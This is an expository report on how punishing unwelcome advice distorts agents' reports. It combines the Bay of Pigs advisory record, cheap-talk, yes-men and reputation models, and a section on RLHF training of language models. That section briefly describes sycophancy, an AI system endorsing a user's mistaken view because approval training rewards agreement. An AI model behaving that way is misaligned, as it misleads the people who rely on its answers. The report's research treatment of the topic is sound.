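# How Principals' Responses to Unwelcome Advice Shape the Honesty of Agents' Reports

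## What is being asked, and the terms needed to follow it

This report asks what happens to the honesty of agents' reports when principals respond badly to unwelcome advice. A principal is a person or body that receives a report, decides on it and can reward or punish whoever made it. An agent holds information or does work for a principal and reports to them. Unwelcome advice is a report or recommendation that contradicts what the principal believes, wants or has already decided. Principals have difficulty relying on agents' information because agents care about how they will be treated for providing it. Economists and political scientists study this as part of the principal–agent problem, which is how to get one party to act in the interest of another who knows less. The evidence comes from mathematical models, laboratories, workplaces and political leaders' dealings with their armed forces.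 More recently, it has also come from AI systems, because developers train many of them on the approval of human judges.

### Kennedy, Schlesinger and the landing in Cuba

In the spring of 1961 President John F. Kennedy had to decide whether the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) should land a small army of Cuban exiles in Cuba to bring down Fidel Castro. After a meeting with his advisers on 4 April, he asked his assistant, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, for his opinion. Schlesinger felt he had answered badly and set out his view the next day in a memorandum, now published in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961-1963, Volume X, Cuba, 1961-1962*. He presumed that Castro's regime was too strong for a single landing to topple, expected a long civil war that would pull the United States in step by step, and concluded, "I am against it". But he thought the risks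 of the operation only "slightly outweigh" the risks of abandoning it, and most of his objections were political.

He also had reason to know which way the decision was going. His earlier *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, from February, mentioned "great pressure within the government" for drastic action. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy was eager to see Castro overthrown but wary of any plan that revealed American involvement. On 6 April Kennedy indicated that he wished to use the exile force. When Schlesinger wrote again on 10 April, he discussed how to contain the political and diplomatic damage. The exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs on 17 April and were defeated by the 19th.

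Kennedy is the principal here and Schlesinger the agent. So far as anyone can tell, Schlesinger reported what he believed. If he had told Kennedy he favoured the landing, that would have been distortion, which means reporting something different from what the agent believes, in the direction the principal rewards. Calling a probable failure an even bet would also have been distortion. Withholding means keeping back information without stating anything false. Schlesinger could have done this by praising the secrecy of the preparations and leaving out the civil war.

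Shirking is a broader term. It covers doing less than, or something other than, what the principal would want if fully informed, and it includes not gathering information. An adviser who suspected that no popular uprising would follow the landing, and deliberately did not ask, would have been shirking even if he then answered every question truthfully. The usage owes much to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Ashbrook's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that Feaver's theory of civil–military relations centres on whether the agent is "working" or "shirking". Even a diligent general is shirking in this sense if he pursues a policy that the president has rejected.

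Real conduct is harder to classify than these invented variations. Notes by General Gray, an officer involved in the planning, record that Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan on 4 April. Two days later, when Kennedy asked him about it, Rusk answered that the plan was as good as anyone could devise. His words don't show whether he had changed his mind or meant that this was the best version of a bad idea. If he meant the latter, he said something true but withheld his objection.

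Withholding an unwelcome fact is also different from reporting one that the reader ignores. In February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, assessed an earlier version of the plan, with a landing near the town of Trinidad. They gave it "a fair chance of ultimate success" in a paper included in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*. In the same paper they warned that supplies would be inadequate against moderate, determined resistance, and that the Cuban army could eventually overcome the beachhead unless a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements came to the invaders' aid. The chiefs had not withheld these warnings from a reader who remembered only the "fair chance", although their choice of that phrase for the last conclusion made the warnings easier to overlook.

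Three more terms describe the conditions under which an agent reports. Cheap talk consists of messages that take no effort or sacrifice to send and that the principal cannot check. On 13 April Colonel Jack Hawkins, a Marine adviser to the exile brigade, telegraphed that he shared its leaders' confidence, and by the State Department's account this largely allayed Kennedy's remaining doubts. Nobody in Washington could check whether Hawkins was as confident as he said. Verifiable evidence is information that an agent can hide but cannot fake; a photograph of jets on a Cuban airfield would come close. Commitment is a principal's ability to bind themselves in advance to how they will respond to a report. Kennedy instead kept himself free to cancel the operation up to 24 hours before the landing. The kind of commitment that matters here is the ability to promise, believably, that no objection will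 ever count against the person who raises it.

### What a principal may punish

"Punishing the messenger" runs together at least three practices, and there is good reason to expect them to act differently on honesty.

A principal may punish an agent for the content of advice. Chester Bowles, then Under Secretary of State, recorded that at a meeting on 22 April, just after the defeat, the president's brother Robert Kennedy was "slamming into anyone who suggested that we go slowly". (This is one participant's account, and he had his own views on the matter.) This kind of penalty depends only on what the agent recommends, so the agent can escape it just by changing the recommendation, whether or not it was right. The penalty therefore punishes honesty directly. It doesn't affect people who already agree with the principal. After a while the principal hears agreement both from people who agree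 and from people who have learned to say they do, and cannot tell them apart.

A principal may instead punish the bad outcome that a report reveals. After the failed invasion, Kennedy considered reconfiguring or dismantling the CIA, according to documents posted by the National Security Archive (2026). Such punishment can make agents more or less honest, depending largely on timing. Before the outcome is settled, an agent who expects to be punished for a failure has a reason to warn of it, and an agency that has suffered for a confident forecast has a reason to be less confident next time. Once the failure has happened, the incentive may reverse. Concealment gains the agent little if the principal will find out anyway, as with a lost battle. But if the principal would learn of the failure only from the agent's report, as with a faulty part that has not yet broken, a penalty for the outcome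 is in effect a penalty for reporting it.

A principal may also punish an adviser's conduct, such as leaking, dissenting in public or disobeying, separately from the advice itself. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) ask when civilian leaders punish officers for shirking. They study two cases in which they find little doubt of insubordination: General Douglas MacArthur's conduct under President Truman during the Korean War, and General Colin Powell's part in blocking President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. A principal who punishes only conduct leaves advisers free to object in private memoranda, and may even encourage them to dissent that way. Schlesinger's objection of 5 April, for example, went to one reader and broke no rule.

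That separation is harder to maintain in practice. An officer who criticises a policy in public gives unwelcome advice and breaches discipline in one act, and colleagues who see him dismissed must guess which of the two was the reason. If they guess that it was the opinion, punishing his conduct will also deter them from giving unwelcome advice in private. A principal who punishes public dissent severely may also find private advice easier to ignore, because an adviser who can threaten to resign publicly is harder to disregard. Both effects are inferred from incentives, and evidence is needed to establish how large they are.

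### When an adviser speaks: a worked example

Suppose an adviser believes a plan is likely to fail and must either say so or keep silent. Speaking has a probability q of stopping the plan, and stopping it is worth V to the adviser. Speaking also brings a penalty P, whether or not the plan is stopped. The expected value of speaking is therefore qV − P.

Silence is not free either. The plan fails with chance p. If it does, there is a chance t that someone traces the silence back to the adviser, who then pays a penalty D for having said nothing. The expected value of silence is −ptD. The adviser speaks if speaking is at least as good as silence, which rearranges to:

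qV + ptD ≥ P

Take q = 0.3, V = 10, p = 0.6, t = 0.5 and D = 5. The first term is 3 and the second is 1.5, so the threshold is 4.5. With the same beliefs about the plan and the same concern for the result, an adviser speaks if the expected penalty is 4 and keeps silent if it is 5. Changing one term at a time gives the following.

| Change from the starting case | Threshold | If P = 4 | If P = 5 |
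|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | speaks | silent |
| q falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | 2.5 | silent | silent |
| V falls from 10 to 2 | 2.1 | silent | silent |
| p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 | 5.25 | speaks | speaks |
| t falls from 0.5 to 0 | 3 | silent | silent |
| D rises from 5 to 10 | 6 | speaks | speaks |

The row for q describes a principal who has made up their mind. This principal can silence an adviser without raising the penalty, because advice that changes nothing is not worth even a modest penalty. In practice, q and P probably change together, because the more firmly a leader has decided, the less an objection can achieve and the more it irritates them.

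The Cuban case shows why V matters. Schlesinger thought the arguments were nearly balanced, so by his own estimate stopping the landing was only slightly better than letting it proceed. When speaking carries a penalty, advisers in that position stop speaking first, while those convinced of disaster may continue. A mild penalty can therefore remove the moderate doubts and leave only the extreme ones, which a principal will find easier to dismiss.

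The expected penalty for silence depends on p, t and D. Feaver's *Armed Servants* uses a similar calculation. According to the USI Library catalogue's description of the book, military obedience depends on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour. Written records raise t. When advisers speak in unminuted meetings, t is close to zero, and because t and D are multiplied, even a severe D has almost no effect.

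The table simplifies by holding V fixed while p changes. If stopping the plan is valuable because it averts a failure, V should rise with p. Suppose a failure is worth −20 to the adviser and a success is worth 5. At p = 0.6, stopping the plan is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5 = 10, as in the starting case. At p = 0.9, it is worth 17.5, and the threshold is 7.5 instead of 5.25. Advisers who are surer of failure will then bear a good deal more to say so.

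In the example, the adviser can only give or withhold the report, not shade it. The principal also draws no conclusion from silence, although a principal who knew these numbers would treat an adviser's silence as weak evidence at best. Economists' formal models include both shading and conclusions drawn from silence.

### How raters' comparisons train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by assigning probabilities to possible continuations. Developers first train it to imitate existing writing and then, usually, selected examples of good answers. The base policy is the model's distribution of answers at this point, before any training on approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the base policy. In the procedure that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, the model generates two candidate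 answers to a query and a person chooses the one they prefer. A rater is the person who makes this choice, or a second model standing in for a person. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a single score so that differences between scores predict the raters' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the predicted chance that a rater prefers an answer scoring a to one scoring b is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

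Developers then adjust the language model so that answers with high scores become more probable and answers with low scores less so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes in this step a penalty for drifting too far from a reference version of the model, typically the base policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists variants including "direct alignment algorithms", which adjust the language model on the comparisons themselves and skip the separate reward model, and rejection sampling, in which the reward model filters candidate answers and developers train on those that pass. Any rating, comparison or thumbs-up that feeds into such training is an approval signal. The rater corresponds to the principal and the language model to the agent. This analogy doesn't require the model to want approval or fear losing it, since the adjustment itself makes some answers more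 frequent and others rarer.

### What models, experiments and records can establish

A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. The example above proves that an adviser who weighs consequences in that way will stay silent if P is large enough. It is not evidence that real advisers weigh them that way, or that P is ever large enough. Formal models are most useful for finding effects that intuition misses, such as the loss of moderate doubts, and for identifying what researchers should measure.

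Experiments can show causes. If researchers randomly assign a penalty for bad news, and reports become rosier only where the penalty applies, the penalty caused the change. The usual doubt is whether results from volunteers playing for small sums apply to officials whose careers are at stake.

Records show what happened when the stakes were real, but they rarely isolate the reason. Schlesinger objected on 5 April and was writing about damage control five days later. His February memorandum already had the same form, with arguments against the drastic decision followed by ways to soften its effects should it prove necessary, which makes it less likely that he retreated under pressure. The inquiry that Kennedy ordered after the defeat found that the Joint Chiefs had given the impression of approving the final plan despite reservations, which looks like withholding. The State Department's *Memorandum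 for the Record* of one of the inquiry's hearings gives another possible explanation, that at that stage there was "no plan—only concepts" and no time to develop one. Haste and fear of the president's displeasure would leave much the same evidence in the files.

The files also have weaknesses. General Gray prepared his summary notes of the April meetings on 9 May, when everyone who had attended knew how the landing had ended and had reason to care who had opposed it. In Gray's notes, Rusk spoke against the plan on 4 April, but in the State Department's later summary, Senator William Fulbright, a guest at the meeting, opposed it and the president's other advisers supported it.

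The balance between these kinds of evidence is somewhat different for AI systems. Researchers can train copies of one language model on different approval signals and compare the answers. This directly tests whether such training produces sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when that view is wrong. They can also repeat the test as often as their resources allow. Such an experiment leaves open whether a commercial assistant, trained on many signals at once and used by people the researchers never met, behaves like the copies.

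## Models in which punishment changes what the agent says

The adviser in the worked example could only speak or keep silent, and the principal drew no conclusion from silence. Economists' models drop both restrictions. Agents can slant their reports, and principals, who know why an agent might do so, decide how much to believe. Each side has to anticipate the other, so economists look for an equilibrium, a pattern of reporting and believing in which neither side would gain by changing only its own part.

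### Why a biased adviser becomes vague

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of advice. An agent knows a fact that the principal does not, and sends a message before the principal acts. The message is cheap talk, meaning that it affects payoffs only through the principal's action. In a simple example, the fact is a plan's prospects, on a scale from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (certain to work), with every value equally likely. The principal wants the plan's backing to equal its prospects, so a plan at 0.5 should get backing of 0.5, and the principal's loss is the square of any difference between the two. The agent wants the backing to be 0.1 higher than the prospects, and economists call this 0.1 the agent's bias.

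A penalty for bad news can create such a bias in an agent who otherwise wants what the principal wants. Suppose the agent minds mistakes as much as the principal does, but the disappointed principal also penalizes the agent 0.2 for each full point by which the backing falls short of 1. Backing slightly above the right level then adds little error and reduces the penalty. The agent therefore prefers backing equal to the true value plus half the penalty rate, which is 0.1 too high.

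With this bias, the most informative equilibrium has only two messages. The agent in effect says "poor" when the prospects are below 0.3 and "good" when they are above it. The principal's best response to "poor" is backing of 0.15, the midpoint of 0 and 0.3, and the best response to "good" is 0.65, the midpoint of 0.3 and 1. An agent who has seen exactly 0.3 would like backing of 0.4, which is halfway between the two responses, so the agent is indifferent between the messages. An agent who has seen 0.2 would like 0.3. The low response misses that by 0.15 and the high one by 0.35, so the agent says "poor".

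Finer reports fail because nothing deters a small exaggeration. If the principal took exact figures at face value, an agent who had seen 0.5 would say 0.6 and get the backing they wanted. A principal who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every figure, and the agent would then say 0.7. Saying a higher number is no harder than saying a lower one, so nothing would stop this escalation. The two coarse messages work because the only possible exaggeration raises the backing by 0.5, which is more than an agent with very poor news wants.

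A third message won't fit. At each boundary between two messages the agent must be indifferent, which in this model makes every interval longer than the one below it by four times the bias. (Pei (2015), in *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition*, also describes this lengthening for an agent biased upwards.) With a bias of 0.1, three intervals would have to be longer than 0, 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. Together they would exceed 1.2, on a scale that is only 1 long. The same arithmetic gives the results for other penalties:

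| Penalty per point of backing withheld | Agent's bias | Most messages possible | Uncertainty left after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 7 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3 | 19% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 100% |

The last column compares the remaining variance with the variance the principal would face without a report. At a penalty of 0.5, the report conveys no information, although the agent still cares about the decision. This is consistent with Crawford and Sobel's general result that closer preferences allow more informative messages. Their original proof that such equilibria exist contained mistakes, but the theorem was correct, and Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired the proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*.

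The agent gains nothing from being vague. Backing still averages 0.5 across all plans, as it would with precise reports, so the agent faces the same displeasure on average and the decisions are worse. The principal would do better if it could credibly commit to following the agent's recommendations. It would then back every plan 0.1 too strongly, for an average loss of 0.01, compared with about 0.031 when it keeps the decision and hears only "poor" or "good".

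Two messages are also only the best case, since an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing always exists (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Cheap Talk*, 2024). If the principal ignores every message, the agent has no reason to make any of them meaningful. An agent who cares only about escaping the penalty wants the same response whatever the facts, and in that case no equilibrium is informative. Knowing more may not help the principal either, because the agent's reports can become less informative when the principal has an independent source (Moreno de Barreda, *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, 2010).

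### Paying for agreement

The principal in that model has a known preference for good news. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) explains how a principal who wants only the truth can still reward agreement. The cause is subjective evaluation, in which a supervisor's judgement replaces a measured result.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarizes a model in which a boss needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best value of a design parameter. An employee can estimate it more accurately by working harder, and the boss has a rougher estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the firm can't pay the employee for being right, only for being close to the boss's estimate. This is sensible when the employee knows nothing of the boss's opinion, because both are estimating the same value, so more careful work brings the employee's estimate closer to the boss's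 on average. But closeness earns the same money however the employee achieves it, so an employee who can also find out what the boss thinks reports a forecast of the boss's opinion.

A simplified case shows the size of the effect. Let the truth follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a variance of 1. The worker's signal s equals the truth plus an error, and the boss's signal b equals the truth plus a separate error. The worker also has a hint h, which equals b plus a third error. Each error has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. The signal s then has a variance of 2, the hint h a variance of 3, and the covariance between them is 1. Standard regression arithmetic gives the best combination for each purpose:

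- to match the boss's signal, report 0.2s + 0.6h;
- to estimate the truth, report 0.4s + 0.2h.

Suppose s = 2 and h = −1, so the worker's own research points to a high value while the hint suggests that the boss expects a low one. The best estimate of the true value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is above average. The report that pays best is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the worker reports a below-average value.

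If the worker had no hint, both formulas would reduce to 0.5s. The best guess about the boss would then also be the best guess about the truth, so the worker would report honestly under the same pay scheme.

With b alone, the boss's remaining uncertainty about the truth has a variance of 0.5. Learning s as well would lower it to 0.333, and the worker's honest best estimate would lower it to 0.357. The report designed to match the boss lowers it only to 0.476, a reduction one-seventh as large as s would give. Much of that report is the boss's own opinion with extra noise, and the boss can't recover s from it even by knowing the weights 0.2 and 0.6 exactly, because the boss doesn't know what hint the worker picked up.

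The hint also weakens the incentive to do the research. Without the hint, obtaining s reduces the expected squared gap between the report and the boss's view from 2 to 1.5. With the hint, it reduces the gap only from 0.67 to 0.6, so the firm would have to pay 7.5 times as much for each unit of reduction to make the research equally rewarding.

Suppose the worker also cares somewhat about being right. If that concern and the pay for agreement weigh equally, the worker in the example reports 0.2, halfway between the honest 0.6 and the conforming −0.2. If pay weighs three times as heavily, the report falls to 0. The firm faces a dilemma because weaker pay for agreement makes the report more honest but also gives the worker less reason to find anything out. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts altogether to keep workers honest. This holds even for workers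 who don't mind risk, whereas economists had usually explained weak incentives by workers' dislike of variable pay. Prendergast also expects the desire to conform to lead to more centralised decision-making, presumably because bosses have less reason to delegate to, or wait for, people who echo them.

*Yes-Men in Tournaments*, by Nyman and Cummins, studies employees who compete for promotion and make investment decisions that agree too closely with the supervisor's preconceptions. This happens when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives. The firm may respond by making promotion worth more, rather than by weakening incentives. The published version finds that the threat of such conformity can push incentives and effort either to zero or above their efficient level, so the prediction about pay depends on how employees compete. *Favoritism in Organizations*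 (Prendergast and Topel, 1993) considers firms that worry about supervisors favouring particular workers, and warns that monitoring supervisors' decisions directly can also create yes men. Prendergast's (1999) later survey of incentives in firms describes the evidence on whether contracts vary as the theories suggest as mixed.

The Overcoming Bias post raises a more basic objection. A boss in Prendergast's model should hide any opinion until the last possible moment, since an employee who already knows it has no reason to work. Yet real bosses surrounded by yes men usually make their views plain. The post suggests that they may want to display dominance, or that their own bosses may judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. The objection limits Prendergast's model, which shows how conformity can arise under a boss who wants the truth but is less useful for a boss who wants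 agreement. The bias in Sobel and Crawford's model fits that second case better.

### When disagreement costs a reputation

The argument holds even without pay. A principal learns about agents from their reports, so an agent who expects to need the principal's good opinion later will consider how each report affects it.

Boot, Thakor and Milbourn (1998) observe in *Killing the Bearer of Ill Tidings* that a firm often cannot separate its evaluation of an idea from its evaluation of the person who analysed it. Agents therefore report the assessments that they believe their superiors already hold. In an invented example, an able analyst judges a project correctly 90% of the time, a poor one 50% and the superior 80%. Able analysts will agree with the superior in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and poor ones in 50%. If the superior initially thought the analyst equally likely to be able or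 poor, agreement raises the probability of an able analyst to about 60%, and disagreement lowers it to about 34%. The superior's inference is reasonable, because disagreement is evidence of poor judgement, but it gives an analyst who can guess the superior's view a reason to repeat it. Boot and colleagues use this pressure to explain herding, "groupthink" and some otherwise puzzling rules that companies use to select projects.

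Advice can damage an agent's reputation for good motives rather than for ability. Stephen Morris's "Political Correctness" (2001) is the best-known model of this kind. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach 2025) retells it with a social scientist who advises a university dean on affirmative action. The dean doesn't know whether the adviser shares her aims or is biased against the policy, and the adviser wants her to think they share the same aims.

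Suppose the dean is 80% sure that the adviser shares her aims, and that the evidence is equally likely to favour the policy or to count against it. A biased adviser always advises against the policy, while an honest, unbiased one does so half the time. When the dean hears advice against the policy, the chance that the adviser is unbiased falls from 80% to two-thirds (0.4 out of 0.6). When she hears advice in favour, she is certain that the adviser is unbiased. So an unbiased adviser with evidence against the policy can lose a good deal of her trust by reporting it. If half of the unbiased advisers in that position endorse the policy instead, the chance that an adviser who speaks against it is unbiased falls to 50%, so the remaining honest advisers lose even more of her trust.

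When the adviser cares enough about reputation, in every equilibrium both kinds of adviser recommend the same thing whatever they have found. The dean learns nothing, even from advisers who want exactly what she wants. She could promise not to dismiss an adviser for unwelcome advice, but that wouldn't solve the problem, because she can't easily promise not to draw a correct inference about the adviser from the recommendation.

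Concern for reputation can also make an adviser more honest. Gehle and von Siemens (2024), in *Social Preferences, Trust, and Communication when the Truth Hurts*, trace this line of research back to a 1985 model by Sobel, in which an adviser with opposed interests tells the truth for a time to keep the influence that comes with trust. Whether concern for reputation makes reports better or worse depends on which message people would expect from a suspect adviser.

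### When the evidence can be checked

Verifiable evidence should make honest reporting easier, because nobody can accuse an agent of inventing a photograph that the principal can inspect. But an agent can still hide bad evidence when the principal thinks the agent might have found nothing, because silence then has an innocent explanation. If the principal knows that the agent has evidence, there is an old argument that hiding it is futile. Silence suggests that the evidence is bad, so the agent with the least bad evidence will want to show it, then the next, until only the worst remains hidden.

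In Orzach's model, an agent may be biased or unbiased, with some probability of each, and may or may not have found verifiable evidence of the relevant fact. Both types want the principal to think they are unbiased. The result depends on which type is more likely to have the evidence. Orzach quotes the economist Glenn Loury's remark that people committed to justice didn't get involved in technical arguments about the effects of boycotting South Africa. Anyone who presented a detailed finding on that question therefore revealed something about their commitments by having looked into it.

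Orzach's simplest example has a state that is either 0 or 1, with 0 more likely. The principal gains 1 by matching the state. A biased agent gains 2 if the principal chooses 1, whatever the state. Suppose the chance of state 1 is 30%, and biased and unbiased agents are equally common. Unbiased agents discover the state 20% of the time and biased ones 60% of the time. If every agent who discovered a 1 disclosed it, three in four of those disclosing would be biased, so disclosure would lower the principal's estimate of the chance that an agent is unbiased from 50% to 25%.

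Suppose now that agents value being seen as certainly unbiased, rather than certainly biased, at 5. An unbiased agent who discloses gains 1 from the better decision but loses at least 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 in reputation, so he keeps quiet. Once unbiased agents keep quiet, anyone who discloses must be biased. A biased agent would then gain 2 from disclosing but lose at least 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in reputation, so he keeps quiet too. Nobody tells the principal when the state is 1, even though she and both types of agent would prefer her to know. She always chooses 0 and is right 70% of the time, compared with 82% under full disclosure.

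In this result, the principal has no wish to avoid hearing the fact. In a version of the model where the state can take many values, agents who care enough about reputation hide every fact that would move the principal in the direction the biased type favours. There is always an equilibrium in which unbiased agents reveal the facts that point the other way, although biased agents hide those at least some of the time. The evidence the principal then hears is real, but it all points away from what the biased type favours. The result reverses if unbiased agents are better informed than biased ones, because showing evidence then improves an agent's reputation. In that case, a strong enough concern for reputation leads all agents to disclose everything.

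Orzach's remedy is commitment by the agent. If agents must choose a disclosure rule before they see the evidence, and the principal can observe their choice, she can treat any rule short of full disclosure as a sign of bias. Agents who care enough about reputation will then all choose full disclosure. His example is a researcher who registers in advance which results a paper will contain. He notes that researchers can rarely bind themselves alone, so someone with access to the data, such as a journal or a sponsor, would have to enforce the plan. Commitment also has a drawback when agents care little about reputation, because a biased agent can commit to a selective rule.

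Orzach's most important assumption is that agents with different motives differ in how likely they are to look for evidence. This seems plausible for politically charged research, but less so for an engineer reporting a cracked part. Inspecting parts is the engineer's job, so finding a crack is weak evidence of motive.

### Silence from kindness, or from fear of seeming unkind

Gehle and von Siemens model bad news that hurts the person who receives it, apart from any decision it affects. An agent who has learned such news can pass it on or pretend to have heard nothing. Passing it on causes the principal pain but allows a better decision, which benefits both. The principal then decides whether to trust the agent with some money, which increases in value if the agent receives it. The principal does not know whether the agent is compassionate or selfish. A compassionate agent feels part of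 the pain they cause and returns a fair share of the money, while a selfish agent does neither.

A compassionate agent may keep quiet out of kindness, while a selfish agent may keep quiet to avoid looking selfish, because the principal takes bluntness as a sign of not caring. If the principal expects everyone to stay silent, both types can have reason to do so.

In one numerical example, revealing bad news raises a decision's value to each agent from 6 to 10. Being trusted is worth 6 to a selfish agent, who keeps everything, and 2 to a compassionate one, who shares. The compassionate agent also loses 3 from sympathy when the news hurts the principal. If speaking destroys trust, both agents keep quiet, because the selfish agent would gain 4 and lose 6, and the compassionate agent would gain 4 and lose 5. If the principal's pain falls enough to reduce the loss from sympathy to 0.6, the compassionate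 agent would lose only 2.6 in total and speaks, while the selfish agent still keeps quiet. So the compassionate agent may be the first to speak as the pain falls, because they have less to gain from keeping the principal's trust.

With the first set of numbers, there is also an equilibrium in which everybody reveals bad news. The principal then learns nothing about an agent's character from bluntness, so blunt agents lose no trust. This equilibrium is better for everyone on average if the alternatives to the middling payoff of 6 are 10 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, good and bad states are equally likely, and the agent learns of a bad state 80% of the time. The principal expects 7 instead of 6, even after subtracting a pain of 5 whenever bad news arrives. Gehle and von Siemens find that the usual methods for ruling out implausible equilibria do not eliminate the silent one. A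 group can therefore stay silent about news that would hurt very little, only because its members expect bluntness to look unkind.

In this model, the principal withdraws trust from messengers because of what the news seems to reveal about them, not to punish them. An organisation that notices its members keeping quiet could wrongly blame a harsh superior. Changing the superior would then do little unless people also interpreted bluntness differently.

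A subordinate may also protect a boss from the consequences of knowing. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, model an employee who conceals valuable but compromising information so that the boss can't be held responsible for it. Their example is the 2014 dispute over American "enhanced interrogation". They write that the president appears to have been deliberately kept ignorant of compromising details in his own interest. The boss rewards this kind of withholding, but the penalty originates with whoever would hold the boss to account.

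### Shading that the principal can undo

Punishing bad news does not always destroy information. A distorted report can still be fully informative if the principal knows how far off it is, as with a clock that everyone knows runs ten minutes fast. The organisation theorists Richard Cyert and James March made this point in 1963, writing that bias in communication has an obvious corollary, "interpretive adjustment" (quoted in Gibbons 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*).

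Suppose a manager reports how many months late a project will be, and the superior imposes a penalty of 2 units for each month reported. Misstating the delay also harms the manager, through guilt or the risk of exposure, and this harm equals the square of the misstatement in months. Understating by one month avoids 2 units of penalty and causes 1 unit of harm, while understating by two months avoids 4 and causes 4. The manager therefore does best to understate by one month, whatever the true delay. A superior who understands this plans for a four-month delay when the manager reports three. If the penalty doubles, the manager understates by two months, and the superior can still recover the true delay by adding two. The same holds if the superior bases the penalty on the delay they infer, since each month of understatement still lowers that inference by a month.

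A known bias of 0.1 did so much damage in Sobel and Crawford's model because misstatement itself carries no penalty in cheap talk. The agent answers each correction with a larger exaggeration, and nothing stops the escalation. The manager, by contrast, stops at one month because a second isn't worth the risk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a literature that mostly treats two extremes, cheap talk and verifiable evidence. Most workplace reports probably fall between them, where agents can invent claims but face consequences for doing so. A known, steady penalty for unwelcome advice does the least harm in these intermediate cases.

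Even then, the principal can undo the shading only if different facts still produce different reports. Agents can't easily report a project as better than "on time", so if they understate delays by one month, every project up to a month late is reported as on time, and the principal can no longer tell those projects apart. With the doubled penalty, the same happens to every project up to two months late. Economists call this pooling. Coarse scales make it worse. On a form that allows only green, amber and red, a small push towards optimism may turn many quite different projects green.

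The form of the penalty also affects what the manager reports. Suppose the superior imposes the same penalty of 9 for admitting any delay, whatever its length. Hiding a two-month delay lowers the manager's payoff by 4 but avoids the penalty of 9, so the manager hides it. Hiding a four-month delay would lower the payoff by 16, so the manager reports it in full. The manager reports all delays of up to three months as "on time" and reports longer ones accurately. The superior therefore learns of a delay only when it is serious, and may well conclude that managers are bad at noticing problems early.

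The principal can also lose information by not knowing how strong the penalty feels to the agent. Suppose managers fear their superior to different degrees, and so understate delays by one month on average, with a variance of 1. Suppose also that true delays have a variance of 4, that delays and understatements are independent and normally distributed, and that the limit at "on time" can be ignored. After the superior corrects a report as well as possible, the remaining variance in the superior's estimate of the delay is 4 × 1/(4 + 1) = 0.8. It would be 0 if every manager understated by exactly one month. The average understatement doesn't appear in the formula, so on these assumptions a consistently harsh superior loses less information than a milder one whose temper nobody can predict. Prendergast's boss has a version of this problem, because the amount of shading in each report depends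 on a hint the boss never sees.

Correcting for shading can also lead more managers to shade. If a new manager truthfully reports a four-month delay, the superior will assume five months and will plan, and perhaps punish, on that basis. The newcomer can learn to understate delays like everyone else, which makes the correction accurate again. If only some newcomers do so, the superior cannot tell shaded reports from honest ones, and no single correction will be right for both.

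## Models in which the agent stops looking, stops working or is replaced

Most of the agents described so far already had their information and had to decide what to do with it. A principal's response to bad news also affects how hard agents work, whether they look for problems, and who holds the job of reporting.

### The cost of rewarding early warning

The obvious remedy for punishing bad news is to reward it instead. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, work out what this costs when the news concerns the agent's own work. A principal hires an agent to run a project, and events follow in this order:

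1. The principal announces what the agent will earn in each case.
2. The agent works hard or slacks, and the principal cannot see which.
3. The agent privately sees a sign of how likely the project is to succeed. Hard work makes a good sign more likely.
4. The agent reports the sign, truthfully or not.
5. The principal cancels the project or lets it run.
6. If the project runs, everyone sees whether it succeeded, and the principal pays the agent.

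The agent's pay cannot fall below a minimum, taken here as zero, so the principal can withhold a bonus if the agent fails but cannot impose a fine.

If the principal cannot cancel the project, it can get early warning of failure without paying extra for it. The agent's pay depends only on whether the project succeeds, so the agent gains nothing by lying about its chances. The principal can also act on the warning, as long as the action doesn't affect the project. For example, a firm that hears its own design will probably fail can license another company's technology as insurance. Work on the design continues, so its success or failure is still evidence of how hard the agent worked.

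Cancelling the project destroys that evidence, because nobody learns how it would have turned out. Suppose, for example, that the principal gains 51 if a project succeeds and loses 51 if it fails, so a project is worth running only if its chance of success is at least one-half. If the agent slacks, every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the average is one-half. If the agent works hard, the average rises to two-thirds, and only a quarter of projects have a chance below one-half. The effort of working hard lowers the agent's payoff by 1.

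Without cancellation, a bonus of 6 for success is just enough to make the agent work, because hard work raises the agent's expected pay from 3 to 4. Suppose the principal wants to cancel every project with a chance of success below one-half. An agent whose project has a 45% chance expects 2.7 from keeping quiet, and will admit the problem only if a cancelled project pays at least that much. To get honest reports for all projects with chances up to one-half, the principal must pay 3 for a cancelled project.

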